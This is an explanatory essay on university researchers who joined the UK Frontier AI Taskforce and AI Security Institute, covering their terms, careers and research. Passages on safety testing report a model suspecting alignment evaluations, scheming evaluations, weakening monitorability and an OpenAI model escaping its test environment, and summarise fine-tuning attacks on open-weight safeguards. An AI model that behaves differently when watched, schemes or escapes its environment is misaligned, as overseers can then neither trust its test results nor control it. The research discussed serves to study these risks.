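# Academic researchers in the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Security Institute

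## Why the government recruited academics in 2023, and on what terms

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a research unit that the UK government set up in 2023 to test the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI) for dangerous abilities. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under both names). Several of the scientists who shaped its research came from universities. David Krueger of Cambridge stayed for about six months. Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield of Oxford became research directors, who set the direction of research while civil servants run the organisation. Academics who make such a move hope to influence policy but risk losing time they need for papers, students and promotion. Whether the move is worthwhile for them depends a good deal on what the government wanted from its recruits and what it offered them.

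### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to what was then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that developers train on huge data sets and can then apply to many tasks. In June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was an investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. The taskforce was modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and had the same delegated authority to make decisions fast, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary.

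The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September, announced the unit's new name and a director, Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Ilott led the civil servants. Hogarth called the unit "a start-up inside government", though it sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the ministry.

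Hogarth argued that without scientists inside government, AI companies would be marking their own homework. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology policy paper that founded the Institute, added two reasons. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results, and some tests required national security knowledge that only governments hold. Under the same paper, the Institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Scientists who joined could therefore inform and persuade, but had no power to block a release.

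The first deadline was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Taskforce's researchers opened it with short demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI had twenty-eight signatories, including the US, China and the EU. Participants also agreed on an international review of the science, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) highlighted nine leading AI companies' agreement to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and Sunak's decision to put the Taskforce on a longer-term footing.

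The second of these took effect before the summit closed. On 2 November, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that the Taskforce would become the Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) that the Institute took on the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT's policy staff kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and building up the UK's own AI capabilities.

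The name change in February 2025 came with a narrower emphasis on crime and national security. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse. In July 2026 a new government broke up DSIT and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an "AI Taskforce" to drive overall AI strategy, which is a different body from the taskforce Hogarth chaired in 2023.

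### One researcher in a department of 1,500

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, and that person had three years of experience. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said a month earlier that nobody in government could get the technology right. Hogarth quoted him and replied that this "cannot be true" if society was to cope with the pace of progress.

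The lone researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD at Cambridge to join in April 2023. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited him as a policy adviser. The Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* page lists his supervisors as Ferenc Huszár and David Krueger. Krueger began working with the Taskforce a few months after Rajkumar joined the government. In July 2023 Rajkumar and Hogarth were doing the Taskforce's first hiring together. Rajkumar later helped create the Institute, the Bletchley summit and the AI Research Resource, a public network of supercomputers.

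Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, said that few people deserved more credit for the UK's progress in AI expertise. Rajkumar said he had spent two years in government, but Hogarth gave his start date as April 2023, less than a year and a half earlier. UKTN also counted time at DSIT's predecessor, so Rajkumar may have advised officials before he took the DSIT post.

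Rajkumar took longer to return to his PhD than he spent in the government job. In April 2025, two years after the pause began, SCAI's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore government AI conference, described him as "currently completing" it. That is the latest dated public account of the degree, so it is unclear whether he has since finished. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* profile also lists a visiting fellowship at Oxford and a vice-chair's role in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A student with three years' experience thus gained a place in national and then European policy, but delayed his degree. Later recruits did not always have to pause their studies. According to MATS's *Xander Davies*, Davies leads the Institute's red-teaming group, which attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses, and is also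 a PhD student at Oxford under Gal.

In June 2023, Hogarth put out a public call for specialists with an online form, which circulated in places like the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. By October, he was calling the recruitment of leading researchers the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. Pay at AI companies had "ballooned", he wrote in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and researchers also wanted the prestige of those companies and the chance to learn there. He wrote that the Taskforce couldn't match the companies' pay but could "compete on mission".

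Besides the mission, Hogarth could offer researchers access to AI models and computing power. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early and deeper access to their models, and the government was paying for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol that the Taskforce's researchers would be able to use. Hogarth presented the supercomputer as a remedy for the "compute divide", the gap in computing power between industry and everyone else. Both offers probably appealed to university professors, though company researchers already had such access and computing power.

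Hogarth wanted tests from "a neutral third party", and universities were an obvious source of people who knew the field and did not work for the companies being tested. Like Gal, academics could also join without resigning from their universities, which matters when the new employer cannot match market pay. But Hogarth never argued for recruiting academics in particular, and he welcomed recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at least as warmly.

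### Counting years of experience

Hogarth judged the hiring by the research team's total years of frontier AI experience. The total was 3 in June 2023, when Rajkumar was the only member. It was over 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. By February 2024 Hogarth was calling it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator), and that month he reported that it had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January.

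Combined years of experience was a reasonable measure of recruitment, since recruitment was the bottleneck. But it counted one person with twenty years in the field the same as ten people with two years each, and the progress reports give no rule for counting part-time staff. The total could also rise without any hiring. The Institute had 23 technical researchers in early February 2024, and a team of that size gains nearly six years of experience every three months if everyone stays. If Hogarth updated each person's total as time passed, between a fifth and a third of the rise from 150 to 168 did not come from hiring.

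The researchers' combined years of experience did not measure their influence, which depended heavily on their position, whom they advised and when they arrived. The total tripled between September and October 2023, before any company had made the testing agreement at Bletchley. It rose by 12 per cent over the following months, when companies made that agreement and the Institute began testing models before their release. Rajkumar contributed 3 of the eventual 168 years, less than 2 per cent, yet Hogarth credited him with having "materially influenced" much of what the UK did on AI safety. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, Hogarth instead gave a headcount of more than 30 technical researchers.

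### Secondment, joint post, leave or advice

An academic can work for government on secondment, in a part-time joint post, on leave or as an adviser, and the arrangement determines who pays, whose rules apply and who teaches the students in the meantime. In a secondment, strictly defined, the home employer keeps the job open, usually goes on employing the person and may recover the salary from the host, though people often use the word for any period in government. In a part-time joint post, the scientist divides the week between two jobs. On leave, the scientist works elsewhere while the university holds the post open, either with university pay (as on a sabbatical) or without it. An adviser gives occasional advice, manages nobody and continues in the main job almost as before.

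The government published little about which of these it had agreed with whom.

| Person | Came from | What the government announced | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | Joining "on secondment" to develop social evaluations (2023) | Secondment |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Research director who keeps his associate professorship (2023) | Two posts at once; division of time not public |
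| David Krueger | Cambridge | "Working with the Taskforce" on its research plans before the summit (2023) | Unknown |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit she co-founded and led | "Working with the Taskforce" on safety infrastructure and societal impacts (2023) | Unknown |
| Christopher Summerfield | Oxford | Research director for societal impacts (2024) | Unknown |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research director (2024) | Apparently a change of job |

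None of these announcements gives hours, a salary or the name of the employer who paid it, so it is unclear, for instance, whether Krueger took leave from Cambridge or fitted the work around his post there. The only two people in the table whom the government described as secondees came from a non-profit. IAPS's *Bill Anderson-Samways* describes a more recent case, a researcher who works mostly for the RAND Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, and is seconded part-time to the Institute. The 2024 partnership with Canada's AI safety institute also included plans for secondments, but between the two governments' institutes.

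The Taskforce had advisory roles from the start, and Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, sat on its advisory board in 2023. An advisory role can also let someone step back from full-time work. Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023 and became the Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her appointment to two roles providing strategic advice, which she combines with a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

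### Conduct rules and pay

Appointees were subject to ordinary government rules, even though the Taskforce was described as a start-up. Every appointment had to comply with DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy and, when it ended, with the business appointment rules, which govern the jobs people take after leaving government.

Hogarth's own case shows how far the conflict policy could reach. In September 2023 the House of Lords committee on communications and digital matters asked how the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was handling his investments. Munby (2023), DSIT's most senior official, replied in October that she had agreed safeguards with him but that the full statement was commercially sensitive. DSIT later published details in a register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Hogarth sold his holdings in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera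 at June 2023 values, so that he gained nothing from events after his appointment, and arranged to make no personal profit from a fourth, Stability AI. He stayed out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and promised not to pass on inside information. He kept working at Plural but took no part in its decisions on AI companies within the Institute's scope. An academic with start-up shares or a consultancy would have had to answer similar questions.

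The business appointment rules exist "to protect the integrity of the government", according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025), which applied the version for former ministers to Sunak's job at Anthropic. For officials, the rules can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. They most restrict someone who leaves for an AI company, and probably have very little effect on a professor who returns to an existing chair.

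The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025), a job advertisement posted in August, gives £105,000 to £145,000 as the general pay range for senior technical staff and offers to consider more for this role. A listing on the jobs site Taffin, whose wording matches the Institute's adverts, suggests how a civil service employer can pay this much. It splits a £145,000 package into a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230.

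Candidates needed a criminal record check and baseline security clearance, and the government preferred those who were also eligible for a counter-terrorism check. Recruits would work under the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. The impartiality requirement may be hard to reconcile with academics' habit of publicly criticising government policy.

The job had narrowed as the organisation grew. In February 2024 three research directors led the science of a team of 23. The 2025 post carried responsibility for one team, such as Safeguards or Control, among about 100 technical staff, with Irving above it as chief scientist. Experience as "an academic lab director" still qualified a candidate. The job was hybrid, and the Institute wanted people in its London office at least three days a week. It also wanted them for at least 12 months, longer than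 Krueger's six months in 2023, and said it "may be able to support secondments". A professor could probably have met those terms with a year's leave or a secondment from the university.

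## David Krueger: a short stay and a public disagreement

Krueger was well known for warning about AI before he worked for the government. Earlier in 2023 he had initiated the Statement on AI Risk, in which the heads of leading AI companies and many professors called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He was an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview from before he joined the Taskforce, describes his interest in governance and how he let his seven PhD students drive their own research.

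### His title and an unsigned paper

Krueger's exact job is unclear. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce called only Gal a research director and described Krueger as "working with" it. By 1 November Krueger was calling himself a research director, in the University of Cambridge website interview *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). Later biographies, such as CIFAR's *David Krueger*, give him the same title, but Hogarth did not use it when he announced Krueger's departure.

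The title was probably genuine, or at least as genuine as anyone else's. In October 2023 the Taskforce also described Rumman Chowdhury as "working with" it. Four months later Hogarth recalled that announcement as naming her a research director, so he seems to have treated the two descriptions as much the same.

The dates don't quite match either. Krueger's CV dates the post from September to December 2023, four months at most, but Hogarth thanked him in February 2024 for six months' work. Krueger may have started before the public announcement or stayed on informally after December, or Hogarth may have rounded up.

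Krueger writes in his CV that he helped with the summit and co-wrote *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published in October 2023 to support the summit. In the paper, the government argued that AI risk needed more research. It focused on evidence for the risks, but acknowledged that some experts thought them overstated. The paper covers harms to society (such as unreliable information, lost jobs and bias), misuse by criminals and hostile groups, and loss of human control.

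The pages on loss of control are the closest to Krueger's interests, and describe two ways it could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might act to increase their own influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and enough ability to overcome countermeasures. The paper stresses that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Krueger and his colleagues later wrote about the first possibility, calling it "gradual disempowerment", and in 2026 he compared it to climate change, as the paper had. This fits with his having worked on those pages, but many AI safety researchers held similar ideas.

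The paper also called safety evaluation "ad-hoc", without established standards or scientific grounding. Users often discovered abilities that pre-release tests had missed. Developers could not explain how their models worked inside, so they had to watch how a model behaved in a limited number of situations and hope that it would behave similarly elsewhere. This is the main technical objection to safety testing, and the government published it just before founding an institute to do such testing.

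A note at the front of the paper states that none of this was government policy. It thanks eight expert reviewers by name, including Bengio and Christiano, but lists no authors. This matters to an academic because appointment and promotion panels mostly give credit for work that carries the candidate's name. Krueger can put the paper on his CV, but the front of it doesn't show that he took part or which pages he wrote. The Institute now follows academic custom more closely, at least in technical work. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), names eight authors.

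### Why he left

The best evidence of Krueger's views at the time is the University of Cambridge interview published on the first day of the summit. He said that technical work such as better evaluations was "urgently needed", and he shared Hogarth's objection to companies assessing their own systems.

But he was already worried about the limits of evaluation and wanted researchers and regulators to know about them. A new way of prompting a model might bring out dangerous abilities or get around its safeguards. It might be impossible to predict how a model would behave after someone trained it on new data or combined it with other tools. He also recommended raising public awareness of the risks.

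In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that Krueger was returning to "academia and advocacy" and thanked him for "a brilliant six months". Hogarth mentioned no disagreement. Just before thanking Krueger, he explained that the Institute had spent the months after the summit consolidating its team around a core research and engineering plan, so perhaps the Institute, too, was ready for the arrangement to end.

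Krueger gave a less friendly explanation in 2026, in Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, which the online magazine Merion West published, based on interviews in April and June. He had hoped for a stronger reaction from governments after the Statement on AI Risk, and he went to work for the British government. He said he "quit pretty quickly", mainly because he could not continue his public outreach and because the work did not seem adequate to the risk. The work was mostly technical research and safety testing, which he considered immature and a source of "false assurances". According to Mattila, he has also called many of the methods "silly" and "BS".

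These accounts can all be true. Hogarth's word "advocacy" fits what Krueger said about outreach, and few chairs would publish a colleague's criticisms in a note of thanks. But Krueger was speaking more than two years after he left, when he was running a campaign to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In 2023 he had described evaluation as an immature tool that urgently needed work, but by 2026 he thought it misled people. His opinion of testing may have become more negative after he left and affected his memory of why he went. I put more weight on the complaint about outreach, if only because it concerns what he himself could and couldn't do.

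It is unclear how tightly the government restricted what he could say. He gave the Cambridge interview while in post, but in it he supported the Taskforce's work. If the Civil Service Code applied to him, it might have barred him from publicly demanding tougher action from ministers, but the terms of his appointment are not public.

Krueger had just persuaded the heads of the leading AI companies to sign a warning about extinction, so losing his public voice was probably a bigger loss to him than a few months away from his papers. A researcher who didn't want to campaign might hardly notice it. Irving, who stayed for two years, called the Institute his "favourite job to date" in *Reflections on AISI*.

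Chowdhury's stay was about as short as Krueger's. She joined from a non-profit in October 2023 and had stepped back by early February 2024. Hogarth wrote that the Institute would find other ways of working with her, "in part" so that she could focus on her other projects, and gave no other reason. He thanked her for "support and advice", which suggests a lighter role than her title implied. In the same report, he announced that Summerfield would lead the work on societal impacts, one of her two areas.

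Chowdhury had an organisation to run rather than a professorship to return to, so short stays were not limited to academics. Both she and Krueger had other commitments, and the summit was over.

### Do safety tests give false assurance?

Krueger's criticism holds only if tests miss dangers and someone takes a good result as a sign that a model is safe.

Evidence that tests can miss dangers has grown since he left. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations typically put a model in an invented situation to see whether it will deceive people or break rules. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, so its good behaviour reveals little.

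A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have done anyway, so the figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96 per cent of cases. The testers would have trouble finding out whether it did, because there were few cases in which it suspected nothing to compare with.

Suspicion matters less in tests of what a model can do. In February 2024 the Institute was planning to test whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they could copy themselves, and how well their safeguards held up. If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, it has that ability, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts or tools. These tests are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

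In its founding policy paper, the AI Security Institute ruled out certifying any system as safe. In December 2026 it wrote that "alignment is not solved" and that developers could not yet guarantee that their systems would behave as intended. It cited recent incidents, including one during its own testing. It also called oversight of models in use "ever more critical". A common method of oversight is to have a second AI system read an agent's actions and written reasoning and stop the agent before it does harm.

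That method is also becoming less reliable. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Irving discussed why current safety techniques may struggle to achieve high reliability.

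So the Institute itself has not offered the assurance that Krueger objects to. A company or a minister still could, by mentioning that the government tested a model and leaving out what the test could not show. But Krueger gave Mattila no example of a British test wrongly reassuring anyone. His example was a release by Anthropic, which he said had relied on "vibes" because it could not evaluate its own models properly. He had also left by the end of 2023, if his CV is right, and Hogarth first reported in February 2024 that testing before release had begun, so Krueger probably saw the plans for the testing but little of the testing itself.

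Weak tests can also cause false alarm. In July 2025 the Institute published a report on evaluations of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the report criticised many of these evaluations for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, and warned that people often exaggerated the results. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took this as evidence that the evaluations were a way to grab headlines, and concluded that people were too worried about AI. Krueger also thought the science was weak, but he concluded that people were not worried enough.

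Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, and people on the forum LessWrong discussed whether it could have copied itself elsewhere. Krueger argued there that OpenAI had to rule this out "to a very high confidence level", however unlikely it seemed. No current test of a model's motives comes close to meeting that standard, so anyone who accepts the standard has a strong reason to want development to stop.

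The critique *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes evaluation supporters' hope that demonstrations of danger will convince people in power to require safety measures or slow AI progress. On this view, a test that finds a danger is useful even if a clean result proves little. This seems a good answer to Krueger as long as governments act on what the tests find, which the Institute cannot make them do.

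### Cambridge, Montreal and Evitable

Krueger stayed at Cambridge until September 2024. He had taken up advocacy again before he left, since *David Krueger*, a profile from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, describes him as a Cambridge professor and a former research director at the Institute. After leaving, he became an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, the AI research institute that Bengio founded. In 2025 he received an AI chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Mila's profile, *David Scott Krueger*, lists his work as technical research, education, outreach and advocacy.

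Krueger founded the non-profit Evitable in 2025 and was advertising for staff by 7 November. He is on leave from his faculty post for 2026 and is not accepting new students. In its appeal for donations, Evitable proposes an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Its plans for 2026 included media appearances, coalitions with other groups and an effort to make AI a prominent issue in the US midterm elections. Evitable also argues that most current AI safety work is unlikely to be enough if alignment turns out to be hard, which is close to what Krueger says about the Institute.

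There isn't good evidence that government drove Krueger out of research or made him prominent. He was already prominent, and Evitable cites the Statement on AI Risk to donors as an example of his record, without mentioning his government post. He had done his PhD at Mila, so he had reasons to return to Montreal that were unrelated to the Taskforce. He moved from one assistant professorship to another. CIFAR's biography mentions the research director post, but it also lists his publications, and nothing public shows how much either counted towards the chair.

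He also spent so little time in government that any effect on his research would be hard to detect. Papers in his field often appear a year or more after the work begins, and a gap of a few months between papers could have many causes. His present leave is easier to explain, since he is working full-time on Evitable. The Taskforce's effect on his career is hard to judge without knowing what he would have done otherwise, and he was already campaigning about AI risk before he joined. His case does show that an academic can leave government after a few months, criticise its work in public and still hold a university post and a research chair.

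## Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield: government research alongside an Oxford post

Gal and Summerfield both worked with the government for much longer than Krueger did, and both kept their Oxford posts. Gal is a machine learning researcher known for his work on Bayesian deep learning, a set of methods meant to let AI systems estimate how uncertain they should be. Summerfield is a neuroscientist who studies how people learn and make decisions, partly by comparing them with artificial neural networks.

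### Gal: from research director to adviser

Gal was the Taskforce's first research director, according to *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, a September 2023 announcement by Christ Church, his Oxford college. He was already the college's tutorial fellow in computer science and the leader of OATML, a university research group, and he still holds both positions.

Gal writes on his University of Oxford web page that he founded the Safeguards team, which tests models' protections against misuse. Five months after he joined, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) was already advertising for someone to lead the safeguards work. Gal may therefore have set the team's direction and left the daily management to someone else, which would suit a director with a second job.

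Gal now calls himself an expert adviser to the Institute and a former research director, but doesn't say when he changed roles. AISI's page *Yarin Gal* still gives his old title, under a banner announcing the new name the Institute took in February 2025. AISI's list of its leaders, published before the Institute left DSIT in July 2026, includes Summerfield and Irving but not Gal. If both pages were accurate when posted, he changed roles between February 2025 and July 2026.

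Gal seems to have become a full professor at least about two years after joining the Taskforce. Christ Church still described him as an associate professor in August 2025, and he now calls himself Professor of Machine Learning. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* page has "Professor" in the heading and "Associate Professor" underneath, but Oxford often addresses associate professors as "Professor", so the heading is weak evidence of his rank. Working for the government evidently didn't prevent the promotion, though it could have delayed or helped it.

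Gal doesn't seem to have published any account of what the government job was like.

### Summerfield: still in both jobs

Wadham College announced the appointment in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* on 23 January 2024, two weeks before Hogarth did. Summerfield leads the societal impacts research, which covers how talking to AI systems affects people and what they use these systems for at work and at home.

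Summerfield still held both posts in 2026. Unsiloed Podcast's *Episode 637* (2026) introduced him in April as an Oxford professor and the Institute's research director, and he gave both affiliations on a paper in June. The University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* profile lists the government job alongside his chair, his Wadham fellowship and a research award from the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity. Neither the profile nor the Institute's list of leaders shows how he divides his time.

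Summerfield's comments in government announcements are about the work, not what it is like to do two jobs. In May 2024, for example, he called a new grants programme "a major step" towards deploying AI safely (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). The programme paid for research on how to protect society as AI comes into wide use.

Summerfield led the programme with Shahar Avin, who came to the Institute on secondment, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The role gave him some influence over which questions other academics would be paid to study, which few professors get from their university post alone. It also created a possible conflict of interest, since Oxford researchers were likely applicants. He would presumably have had to stay out of decisions on their bids.

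### Gal's study of open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps its weights private can screen what users ask and what the model answers. When the weights are public, a user can train the model a little further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing protections usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

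They aimed to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, using biology relevant to biological weapons as their example. They first searched the training text for words on a blocklist, and about 8 per cent of documents contained at least two of them. A small AI classifier could then check those documents and restore the harmless ones. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

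O'Brien and colleagues then trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge with an existing set of multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the options together.

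On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, over ten times what the best existing protections could withstand.

The method has some large gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, reduced this problem. But all the defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

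Ten thousand steps is also not very many. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can do that can probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good training material may be harder to get than computing time, since the data and tests they used had cost their creators over $200,000. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their models were also small, and their questions were only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

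Seven of the ten authors list the Institute as an affiliation. The other three are from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Only Gal and his PhD student Xander Davies list Oxford, and both list the Institute too. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea, and her colleague Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and training. Stephen Casper of the Institute led the attacks and the comparison with other safeguards, and wrote much of the paper with O'Brien. EleutherAI developed the filters on chips donated by the cloud computing company CoreWeave, and the attacks ran on the Isambard cluster in the UK.

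The paper lists Gal's contribution as "extensive advising", which he shares with Irving and Biderman. Christ Church's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025) called him the senior author, but in machine learning the senior author is usually listed last, and here that is Biderman. Professors normally advise on research whether or not they have a government job, so the paper is better evidence of what the Institute's staff could do than of how much time Gal had left for his own research.

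### Summerfield's study of political persuasion

Summerfield had a larger part in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues, with a combined 76,977 participants.

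Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on people's opinions. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the main stage, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had worried AI would do, added less than half a point on average.

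Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. The same instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. In the later version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 per cent with the other instructions.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A possible explanation in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* is that models run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

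More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. However, the participants were paid. They could have stopped after two exchanges and on average continued for seven, but it is unclear how many people would argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes in ordinary life.

Five of the ten authors list the Institute as an affiliation, and two of them, Summerfield and the joint lead author Kobi Hackenburg, also list Oxford. Summerfield helped conceive and design the study and was one of its two senior authors. Other Institute staff helped train and run the models. The team also used Isambard-AI, the supercomputer that Hogarth had offered to recruits in 2023.

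The Institute's own board approved the research, which the ethics committees at Oxford and MIT also reviewed. The researchers released their code, and the journal Science published the study in December 2025.

The study also suggested that AI might outdo even the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested this with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Five of the eight authors, including Summerfield, list the Institute as an affiliation.

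Few university labs could run experiments on this scale alone. The Institute contributed engineers and computing power, and the academics brought colleagues from several universities and a practice of publishing their work. But both Gal's study and Summerfield's were on subjects the Institute was willing to discuss in public, so they don't show how much unpublished work the two men did.

Academics can also get some of these benefits without joining AISI. On its *Academic Engagement* page, AISI invites researchers to work with its staff on projects that usually last four to six months, and it sometimes offers funding or computing power. The results are public, often as joint conference papers. Researchers at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon have done such projects. For someone who mainly wants co-authors and computing power, this is probably better than a government job, though it gives them much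 less say in what the Institute works on.

### What an academic gives up

There is little direct evidence that government work has taken time from either researcher's Oxford post. Gal lists a course that he taught in 2023–24, the academic year that began just after he joined the Taskforce. He lists none since, though there were also gaps before he joined. He is open to applications from PhD students and postdocs but says he has no capacity for interns, without giving a reason. Summerfield has kept his lab and his Wellcome award.

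Counting papers wouldn't settle whether Gal and Summerfield now spend less time on their own research. Both lead groups whose members keep publishing papers that carry the professor's name, so a drop might not show in the total for years, if ever. Their students are the most likely to notice, since they may get shorter meetings and slower comments on drafts. Other students may benefit. Davies, for example, may have got his job at the Institute partly because of his supervisor's role there, though his experience may not be typical.

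Some government work also never becomes a paper. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that a lot of the Institute's activity is "behind the scenes". A researcher could spend months testing an unreleased model without producing anything that a promotion panel can read. Krueger's unsigned discussion paper is a milder example. Although it is well established that some of the work stays private, it is unclear how much this has harmed anyone's academic career.

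Promotion panels vary, but they normally give the most weight to research and teaching. A panel might regard a senior government post as a sign of distinction, and Gal's promotion is consistent with that. It would probably be less impressed by a junior researcher's year of confidential testing, because it would have to judge that work from a manager's reference.

Holding a government post could also make it harder to get research grants. Applications take weeks to write, and funders want to know that the lead researcher has time for the project. Someone who helps run a government grants programme may have to avoid applying to it.

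### How the REF treats government work

The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic assessment of UK university research, affects what departments can reward. In the last completed round, in 2021, publications and other outputs counted for 60 per cent of the overall result, effects outside academia (which the REF calls impact) for 25 per cent, and the research environment for 15 per cent.

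An academic could count towards a department's entry while working mostly elsewhere, as long as the university still employed them for at least a fifth of full-time hours. The department had to submit an average of 2.5 outputs for each full-time post, with at least one from every person it entered. It could ask for a small reduction if someone had spent a year or more outside universities without doing academic research, for instance on secondment. The reduction was half an output for an absence of 12 to 28 months. Krueger's six months would have been too short to qualify, and Gal and Summerfield probably wouldn't have qualified because they carried on doing research.

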